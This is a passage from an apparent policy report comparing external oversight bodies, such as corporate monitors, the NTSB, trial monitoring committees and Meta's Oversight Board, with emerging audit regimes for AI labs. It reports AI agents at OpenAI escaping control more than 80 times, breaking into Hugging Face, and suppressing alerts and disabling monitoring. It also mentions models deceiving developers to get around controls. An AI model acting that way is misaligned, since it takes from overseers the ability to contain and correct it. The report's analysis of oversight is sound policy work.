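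In 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found that HSBC had moved millions of dollars for a Ponzi scheme while Cherkasky was monitoring the bank, which gave people a reason to want his report. The finding doesn't prove that he did a poor job, because outsiders can't compare what he reported with what prosecutors did about it.

| Overseer | Who receives its reports | Who can act on them |
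|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's technical committee | The governments that sued | A judge, if the governments bring other evidence |
| Apple's monitor | Apple, the governments that sued and the judge | The judge |
| Facebook's assessor under the 2012 order | Facebook, and the FTC on request after the first report | The FTC, through the courts |
| HSBC's monitor | HSBC, the Justice Department and bank regulators | Prosecutors and regulators |
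| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, then the public with redactions | Anthropic |

METR's readers get more than HSBC's customers did, but none of them can make Anthropic act.

### Boeing and the return of the penalty

In Boeing's case, the threat of a penalty returned and later eased. After two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people, prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to deceive the regulator about the plane's flight-control software. In January 2021 Boeing signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement worth $2.5 billion. The agreement did not impose a monitor, and Boeing reported on its own progress.

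Two days before the term ended in January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department said that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, pay another fine and accept a monitor for three years. The threat worked as intended, because breaching the first agreement led to a harsher one.

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected Boeing's plea agreement in December 2024. He objected to a diversity provision for selecting the monitor. He also thought the agreement sidelined the court, because the government would choose the monitor and following the monitor's recommendations was not a condition of Boeing's probation.

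In May 2025 the new administration agreed not to prosecute Boeing, which would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including more money for the families of the dead. The agreement called for a compliance consultant instead of a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, saying he disagreed that this served the public interest but had no power to stop it. Boeing can still be prosecuted if it breaks the new agreement, but that threat is less credible because the government had already found one breach and ended up giving the company a deal without a conviction or a monitor.

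The change at Boeing fitted a wider policy. In a May 2025 memorandum, Matthew Galeotti, who led the Criminal Division, told prosecutors to impose monitors only where the benefits outweighed the cost and the burden on business. They should consider how likely serious crimes are to recur, whether another regulator already oversees the company, and how good its own controls are. When they do appoint a monitor, they must cap its fees, approve its budget, and meet with the monitor and the company together at least twice a year. The department also reviewed existing monitorships. It ended those at Glencore, a commodities trader that had pleaded guilty to bribery and market manipulation, well before they were due to finish.

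Fee caps are sensible after disputes like Apple's. Early releases are riskier, because other companies learn from them to wait for a friendlier government. An AI lab would have a weak case against a monitor under Galeotti's second test, since no American regulator supervises labs as the Federal Reserve supervises banks. But the memorandum covers only the Criminal Division and does not bind the states, which were the first to act against AI labs.

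### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the day the company presented its embedded assessments. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face break-in "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own policies while assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate.

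The state makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI's assurances could count as fraudulent if they misled people. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Courts traditionally applied public nuisance to problems such as blocked roads and polluted water. Bonta argues that anyone with a computer on the internet now bears the risk of OpenAI's experiments.

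Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California wants restitution, the surrender of profits, $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation, and orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It does not list a monitor, but California's unfair competition law lets a judge make whatever orders are necessary to prevent such competition, including appointing a receiver to take charge of property. In an earlier nuisance case, California courts ordered three companies to pay into a fund, managed by a receiver, for removing lead paint from homes. A monitor who only inspected and reported would intrude less than a receiver. The two sides could also agree to a monitor in a settlement.

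The money may matter less than the orders. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

This amount is trivial for OpenAI. A judge could count violations differently, for instance by treating every misleading statement to a customer as a violation. California courts counted in a similar way in a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh, and the penalty came to $302 million. For intentionally breaking an injunction, the law adds a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, or per day if the violation continues, which is only about $2.2 million over a year. A monitor at OpenAI would therefore get most of its force from the judge's power to restrict dangerous tests, since the company could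 afford the fines.

OpenAI denies that it deserves to be singled out. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published since July, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. Other labs have had incidents, but that doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

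The state describes much less cooperation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. These are allegations, and OpenAI may have had legal grounds for withholding some material. A monitor inside the company could compare the 80 incidents with the internal logs and check containment, which is not the main focus of any of OpenAI's agreements with its assessors.

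The suit could also make labs more guarded with their voluntary evaluators. Boone noted that Bonta drew on OpenAI's own disclosures, including one in October that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Labs' lawyers will notice that an honest report can be used as evidence. The Microsoft judgment dealt with this by keeping the committee's findings out of court, but this made a violation harder to prove. A better rule for AI might protect a lab that reports a problem promptly and remove that protection if the lab conceals one.

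### The suit to freeze frontier development

Four days before Bonta, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund asked the same court for a much broader order. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the four nonprofits want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny (2026), in *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, reported that the complaint treats recursive self-improvement itself as an unlawful practice and quotes the companies' executives warning of catastrophe. No court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response by 13 November.

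Suing is harder for private groups than for an attorney general. They must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and they cannot collect civil penalties. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case between a medical association and the insurer Aetna. The groups must still persuade a judge that building a more capable model is unlawful before it has harmed anyone in particular, and that one state court should halt work at five companies.

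A judge who believed the danger but thought a freeze excessive might prefer narrower orders, with a monitor to check compliance. Many of the prison and school cases developed this way, but for AI labs it is only a possibility so far.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

Bonta already had a continuing role at OpenAI when he sued. The company began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. To do so, it needed Bonta and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, not to object, and both set conditions.

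The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that on questions of safety and security, the new company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit appoints those directors and can remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

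The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds continuing contact with the state:

- Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
- OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a change of control or of the company's mission.
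- The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review those changes.
- Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco court.

The agreement provides for no monitor, no general right to inspect OpenAI's systems and no stated penalty for a breach. Its notice rules would help much more with a corporate takeover than with an escaped AI agent. Within a year California had turned to subpoenas, and Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had served one too. Bonta's suit rests on consumer and nuisance law, which suggests that the agreement was not the most useful tool for responding to the break-in.

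The safety committee is the strongest part of the arrangement. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for model delays and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, describes this testimony in its September update. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so an outside evaluator at OpenAI can at least give evidence to people who can stop a release. OpenAI must tell California before it materially changes the committee's authority.

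But the agreement doesn't require the committee to act on a finding or pass it to the state. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff to oversee the company. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes before the July break-in. The nonprofit's board still overlaps heavily with the company's. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring after one year, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, are not also on the company's board. Christiano was appointed in September, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline.

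A federal investigation may lead to stronger oversight. The same review notes that the FTC formally demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. If that investigation ended in a settlement, the FTC could ask for a long-term assessor, and its experience with Facebook has taught it to require independent testing.

California's agreement with OpenAI ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot wait for it to expire, as a company can with a three-year monitorship. But California and Delaware both elect their attorneys general, and a future attorney general with other priorities could attend every quarterly meeting, ask few questions and never take a dispute to court.

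## Expert committees that can only recommend

Some overseers have no court or prosecutor to enforce their findings, yet companies and governments follow most of their advice. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules or impose fines, says that recipients act on more than 80% of its recommendations. Meta's Oversight Board, which advises the company on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, reports a figure of 75%. Both figures include advice that was easy to follow. But advice can work even when following it is expensive. Pfizer abandoned a promising drug on the advice of a committee that had no power to give orders.

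### The NTSB's right to an answer

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s. Its investigators can enter the scene of an accident, inspect records and subpoena witnesses. They let manufacturers and airlines help gather facts, because those companies know their own equipment, but the board alone decides the probable cause. People who sue for damages after an accident cannot use the board's final report as evidence, though they can use the facts investigators collected. This restriction makes it easier for engineers to speak openly, as did the rule that kept the Microsoft committee's findings out of court.

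The board's recommendations are not binding, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond to them. The statute allows 90 days for a formal written response to each one (govinfo). An internal department order shortens this to 30 days for urgent recommendations (DOT, 2026). The Secretary must give a timetable for whatever the department adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses, according to PolicyRisk's *§1135 Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations*.

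This is a "comply or explain" rule. It carries no penalty, but it makes refusal riskier because journalists and members of Congress can quote an official's reasons after the next crash. The duty covers only the department, so a railway or an aircraft manufacturer can leave the board's letter unanswered.

The NTSB grades the responses itself. Under the categories in NTSB's *Status Explanation*, it can accept a different solution that meets the same goal, and it keeps a recommendation open while the recipient is still working on it. For 2025, NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists 131 new recommendations, 67 that the board closed as acceptable and 9 that it closed as unacceptable. The acceptance rate among those closed recommendations was

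67 / (67 + 9) = 88%

Open recommendations don't enter this calculation, so a recipient that delays for ten years does not lower the rate until the board gives up.

Older acceptance rates may also hide bad years, because they are probably running totals since 1967. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the rate between 80.5% and 82.5% in every year from 1988 to 2008. It never moved by more than 0.4 percentage points from one year to the next, and separate annual rates would probably vary more. In 2019 the NTSB gave a similar average for its whole history, covering more than 14,900 recommendations.

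### Advice to stop a clinical trial

In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor the company knows who is getting the new drug. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results during the trial and advises the company to continue, change or stop it. The company usually sets up the committee, pays its members and gives it a written charter. American regulations require a committee only for some emergency research on patients who cannot consent, but public funders and ethics boards often insist on one. The committee knows more about the results than the company it advises, whereas METR sees at most what Anthropic's own risk team sees.

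Checking results early creates a statistical problem. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a committee checks the data five times and accepts any result that luck would produce 5% of the time. It then has about a 14% chance of wrongly declaring success at some point. Many trials avoid this with a rule that the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979. For five equally spaced checks, the difference between the groups at check k must be larger than

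2.04 × √(5 / k) standard errors

At the first check, the threshold is more than 4.5 standard errors, a result luck alone would produce about once in 200,000 trials. By the fifth check it falls to 2.04, close to the usual standard. The company accepts the rule before anyone sees a result, so it cannot easily dispute the threshold afterwards. Committees usually need less evidence to recommend stopping a trial because of harm.

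In December 2006, an expert committee recommended that Pfizer stop a trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, in some 15,000 people. The committee had found that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer, which had spent about $800 million on the drug, ended the trial and gave up the drug the same day. It could have refused, but it would then have had to keep giving patients a drug its own advisers linked to extra deaths. The Food and Drug Administration could also have halted the trial, and patients' families could have sued.

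No public register records how often companies follow these committees' advice. Open refusals seem to be rare, but the committees usually advise companies to continue unchanged, which is easy to do, so a high overall rate of compliance would be weak evidence that companies follow unwelcome advice.

A committee can also correct what a company tells the public. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The committee monitoring the trial complained to the company and government officials that the figure might rest on outdated data, and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases published the complaint within a day. AstraZeneca issued a revised figure of 76% later that week. METR raised a similar complaint about Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2", but did so months after the company published it. The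 vaccine committee also had a public agency to publicise its complaint while AstraZeneca still needed a regulator's permission to sell the vaccine in the United States.

### The board that could not vouch for Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened a centre in Banbury, England, in 2010 under an agreement with the British government. The centre's staff searched Huawei's equipment for security flaws. Huawei employed them, but they held British security clearances and could read the company's source code.

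After a parliamentary committee criticised this arrangement, the government added an oversight board in 2014. A senior British cybersecurity official chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. An accounting firm also checked each year whether the centre was working independently of Huawei. This check was similar to the outside review of conflicts of interest that Gyges challenged METR to accept.

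The board reported every year to the government's National Security Adviser and published its reports. They mainly judged how confident Britain could be of managing the risks. The early reports were reassuring, but in July 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance. One reason was that the centre could not confirm that the code it inspected matched the software running in British networks. In March 2019 the board reported no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. In one product, the centre had found 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption library.

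An auditor that withholds assurance only has to show what it could not confirm, not prove that something terrible will happen. The company must then supply the missing evidence. This approach could suit AI, which still lacks settled measures of risk. Even without such measures, an evaluator could establish that a lab's records do not show which agents its monitors covered.

The board did not calculate an acceptance rate. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on improving its engineering, but the 2019 report found no credible plan for the work. In January 2020 the government limited Huawei to a minority share of less sensitive parts of the 5G network, and in July it told operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The immediate reason for the second decision was American sanctions, which would have forced Huawei to use unfamiliar chips. The board's reports had established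 that the equipment was difficult to check, but they probably would not have led to a ban by themselves.

### A surveillance board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counterterrorism programmes. A 2007 law made it an independent agency with five members, no more than three of them from one party. It can see classified records and question officials, but it cannot stop a programme. It must tell Congress about any proposal that the government carried out against its advice.

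In January 2014 the board examined the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records, which Edward Snowden had exposed the year before. The board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The majority concluded that the programme lacked an adequate legal basis and should end, while two members opposed ending it. Congress banned the bulk collection in June 2015. By then a presidential review group had also criticised the programme, an appeals court had found it unlawful, and the law behind it was about to expire, which forced Congress to vote. The board supplied an argument based on classified evidence that few other critics could have seen.

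In 2016 the board reported that the government had acted on all 22 recommendations from its first two surveillance reports. That count included recommendations that agencies had only partly adopted or had only taken significant steps towards adopting.

The board's legal mandate did not protect its members from dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democrats. One seat was already vacant, which left the board with one member, two short of a quorum. The law gave members six-year terms but did not say that a president needed a reason to dismiss them. A district judge ruled in May that Trump had removed two of the three unlawfully, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

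Before this happened, Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* had proposed the board as a model for overseeing AI in national security, where secrecy makes it hard to go to court. The argument for expert access still holds. Members of a new board would need stronger protection from removal, though even an explicit rule may not be enough. The law allows a president to remove NTSB members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 anyway.

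### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, announced its Oversight Board in 2018. *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, says the company was in crisis after privacy scandals and allegations that it had contributed to human rights abuses, and that it was deciding alone what billions of people could say on its platforms. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* adds that people inside Facebook had come to think executives should not make such decisions by themselves.

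Meta wrote the charter that sets the board's mandate. The board's members, currently 20 according to the Oversight Board (2026), can order Meta to restore or remove an individual post, and Meta has agreed to obey. They can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to but may reject. In 2019 Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust so that it could not punish the board for a decision by cutting its funding, and it has since added more.

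Meta's Oversight Board depends on the company for much of its information. In 2021 the board publicly complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. The board could not search Meta's systems to find out what else was missing.

*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, by Meta's Louise Turner (2026), says that Meta had responded to 326 of the board's recommendations by the end of 2025. It gives examples of changes but no adoption rate. After one recommendation, Meta gave users more specific notices when it removed a post because a government had reported it under local law. Over a year, the share of such cases in which users got a notice rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* explains that the board's own 75% figure covers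 every recommendation to which Meta agreed to make at least some changes, so a promise to adopt a small part of a proposal counts as much as a promise to adopt all of it.

Meta can also change its rules without asking the board. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily and outside its regular procedure. Although the board could order Meta to restore one person's post, it had no say in rules that affected everyone.

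Accepting a recommendation does not always solve the problem either. In February 2024 the Oversight Board called Meta's policy on manipulated media incoherent, and Meta responded by labelling more AI-generated content. In September 2026 the board was still calling the company's rules on AI deepfakes inadequate, as Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

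### What the board's members say about AI labs

Several members think AI companies should learn from this experience. *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026), published three days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, uses it to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens because he knew he would later want to change course. A lab is in a similar position if it accepts an overseer when that is convenient and later wants to dismiss it because a finding threatens an important release.

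In October Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Evelyn Aswad is a law professor and one of the board's four co-chairs. Two other members, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, offered a more detailed standard in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*. They want AI companies to consider independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. At a minimum, such a body should have:

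- funding that the company cannot withdraw
- members from around the world, with fixed, staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause
- a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, and a duty to act
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

METR's funding meets the first condition, but METR has no fixed term at Anthropic and makes no binding decisions. Anthropic also does not appear to have promised to answer each of METR's recommendations by a deadline.

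Parts of the members' model would not transfer easily. Meta's board judges whether a post breaks a written rule, and both sides can look at the post. An AI evaluator often has to investigate for weeks before it knows whether there is anything to judge. Nossel raised a related problem in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, complaining that the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 was "about vibes, not rights". An overseer cannot easily tell whether a company has broken a promise to make its model caring or wise.

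The Oversight Board's members also have an interest in this advice, because they are recommending an institution much like their own. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, reported in July that the board was trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. Work for another company would bring it credibility and possibly new money at a time when Meta seems to be reconsidering the relationship. This interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and the members admit that their board is far from perfect. Another article in Just Security treats such boards as only one layer of oversight, alongside civil society groups, academic laboratories and councils of users, and lists the board's origin in the company among its flaws.

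### High acceptance rates and easy advice

A committee can improve its acceptance rate by asking for less. If e is the share of its recommendations that are easy, a is how often recipients adopt the easy ones, and c is how often they adopt the costly ones, then

acceptance rate = e × a + (1 − e) × c

Two hypothetical committees each make 100 recommendations to the same company, which adopts 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the difficult ones. The cautious committee makes 80 easy recommendations and 20 difficult ones. The company adopts 76 of the easy ones and 4 of the difficult ones, an adoption rate of 80%. The bolder committee makes 40 easy recommendations and 60 difficult ones. Its adoption rate is only 50%, but the company makes 12 difficult changes, three times as many.

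The published figures don't separate recommendations that are easy to follow from those that are difficult or expensive. The changes that the NTSB attributes to its recommendations include better inspection criteria and clearer assembly procedures for the DHC-3, a small propeller plane. These changes may save lives, but they require much less of the recipient than installing a new safety system on every railway in the country.

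After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began recommending automatic controls that stop a train when the driver fails to. Railways objected to the cost, and the regulator did not require the controls. In September 2008, a driver who had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and 25 people died. The next month, Congress passed a law requiring the technology on many lines, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. Over those five decades, the NTSB investigated more than 150 accidents that it believed the controls could have prevented, in which about 300 people died. For much of that time, recipients accepted more than 80% of the NTSB's recommendations overall.

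So the objection is largely right about the rates, but advice without enforcement can work even when following it is a heavy burden. Pfizer gave up torcetrapib within a day, and Congress ended the telephone programme in under 18 months. The measure would be more useful if the committee recorded the likely burden and importance of each recommendation before sending it, and later reported how long adoption took. Someone other than the committee or the recipient should check the result, since a high rate makes both look better. Even then, nobody could count the burdensome proposals that a committee never made because it expected a refusal.

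### When advice gets followed

Four conditions seem to help, though five bodies in such different fields cannot show how much each one contributes.

| Body | Duty to answer publicly | Who else can act | Can outsiders check the result? | Security of tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Yes, for the transportation department | Regulators and Congress | Usually | Protected by law, but the president removed a member in 2025 |
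| Data monitoring committees | Not usually | Drug regulators and ethics boards | Yes, if the trial stops | Depends on the charter |
| Huawei centre's oversight board | No | The British government | Partly, through its annual reports | Government chair; Huawei could not dismiss the board |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Yes, under its charter | Mostly Meta itself | For many published rules | Fixed terms and a trust fund |
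| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | No general duty | Congress, the president and courts | Partly, because of secrecy | Weak |
| METR at Anthropic | No announced deadline | Mostly Anthropic itself | Partly, because of redactions | Anthropic can end its access |

The possibility that someone else will act appears to matter most when advice is expensive to follow. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* takes this argument furthest, claiming that AI evaluations make sense only if regulations require outside audits and action after a worrying result, and that evaluators' work draws effort away from passing such regulations. The railway case supports the first claim, because decades of good advice achieved little until Congress acted. But no regulation required Pfizer to obey its committee. It was enough that regulators, courts and doctors could all have made refusal very damaging to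 the company. The NTSB's history counts against the second claim, because Congress could act within weeks of the Chatsworth crash partly because investigators had spent decades explaining what to install.

Specific advice is harder to evade because anyone can see whether a trial has stopped or a railway has installed a control system. A company can claim to have "strengthened its safety culture" without changing much. Accident investigations tend to produce specific advice because they start from what has already gone wrong. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm as well as models and company practices. An evaluator investigating the July break-in could recommend, for example, that OpenAI run cyberattack tests only while a monitor is reading the agents' reasoning. Anyone with access to OpenAI's logs could later check whether it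 had complied.

A duty to answer works best on advice that a company would otherwise quietly ignore. Meta has such a duty and still chooses which recommendations to adopt, but readers can see its reasons. Anthropic could make the same commitment now, with the NTSB's deadlines of 90 days in general and 30 days for urgent matters, without giving METR any new power over its models. Redactions would weaken some explanations, but the reasons for refusing to monitor a group of agents could seldom all be trade secrets.

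Secure tenure is harder for a company to provide voluntarily. Anthropic could sign a multi-year contract with METR that allowed dismissal only for a serious breach, such as leaking secrets, and let an arbitrator decide whether one had occurred. The trust fund and fixed terms of Meta's Oversight Board are a step in this direction, although they didn't stop Meta from changing its rules without consulting the board.

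## The legal basis for auditing AI labs today

Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but no federal statute requires them to, and breaking the promise carries no stated penalty. California and New York laws require large labs to publish safety policies and describe how they use outside evaluators, but neither law requires a lab to hire one. The European Union comes closest to imposing a legal duty. Its code of practice calls for independent external evaluation, and the European Commission can now evaluate models itself and fine companies that refuse to cooperate.

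### The White House accord

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the signatories accepted on 29 September:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
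3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord's checks look much like those on the accounts of American listed companies, which have internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of independent directors. Jay Clayton, who chairs the administration's AI task force, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees that system. But the accord's layers have no law behind them, whereas in accounting, laws and stock exchange rules require the layers, a regulator inspects the accounting firms, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

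The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out that the agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The agreement also does not look like an enforceable contract, since American contract law generally requires each side to give something in exchange, and the government does not appear to have promised the companies anything. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

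Trump also doubted that outsiders could easily get into such complex models, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would respond. He did not mention the FTC, which can act when a company misleads consumers about its safety practices.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no dates until the task force met all six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the commitments the White House published that evening.

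| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and dates for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

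Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will check, and it writes those standards itself. As Stan noted, the auditors have no deadline. The commitments also do not specify who is qualified to audit, what the auditor may see, who may dismiss it, or whether it may publish anything.

Even the auditor's task is unclear. Mascellino describes an assessment of whether a company's controls work, while The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes an assessment of whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A December White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". These tasks differ because monitoring software can run as planned and still miss a model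 deceiving its developers. A company could therefore pass an audit of its controls even if its model would fail an audit of its behaviour.

Anthropic and OpenAI could probably meet the December deadline by naming the evaluators they already have. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have more to arrange, but the published commitments would allow them to hire a consulting firm for a few weeks to confirm that certain written procedures exist.

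### Federal review before a release

Trump had already created a separate process in June through Executive Order 14409. Under the order, developers can choose to let the government check their most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, Newsday (2026) reported. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

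The administration has not published the framework that puts the order into practice. In September, a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask for its release and to object to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. A month later the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

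Under licensing, a company needs permission before it may act. A voluntary scheme can have a similar effect, because a lab that wants government contracts or fears retaliation from the administration may not feel free to refuse. This pressure can be more effective than a small fine. It is also unpredictable, because the company has no published rule to rely on and may have no decision to appeal.

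The review does little for auditing because it comes too late to cover most of training and internal use. An outside auditor also cannot tell the public whether a lab kept to terms the public has never seen.

CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, has the technical staff to do more, but it tests models by agreement with their developers, so it cannot force a lab to let CAISI staff in or to fix a fault. Although it is formally part of the Commerce Department, its staff now reportedly answer informally to the White House. This could give their findings more weight, since companies will take the White House seriously. It could also make the findings less credible, because an administration that opposes new AI rules has a reason to prefer reassuring results, and an informal chain of command leaves few records of who asked for what.

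Congress could settle these questions but has not. On the day of the accord, senators blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House AI task force report, and that consensus was elusive.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a lab must:

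- publish a safety framework and keep to it
- describe in the framework how it approaches the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards
- state, when it releases a new model, how far outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months
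- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law sets no minimum amount of outside evaluation. A lab could arguably comply by stating that it rarely uses outside evaluators and then reporting that none took part. Readers would at least know this, which might embarrass a lab whose rivals all report outside testing.

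The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can qualify without any such harm, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused little damage, so a lawyer could argue that it was not reportable.

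Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. A lab can incur them for a missing report, a materially false statement about its management of catastrophic risk, or a failure to follow its own framework. Private plaintiffs have to sue on another basis. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the break-in. The plaintiffs allege a violation of California's computer fraud law and cite SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

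SB 53 also allows redactions for reasons such as protecting trade secrets and public safety. The lab must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. METR's agreement with Anthropic already allows similar disclosure. The duty to keep the original is more useful to an investigator, who can seek it later.

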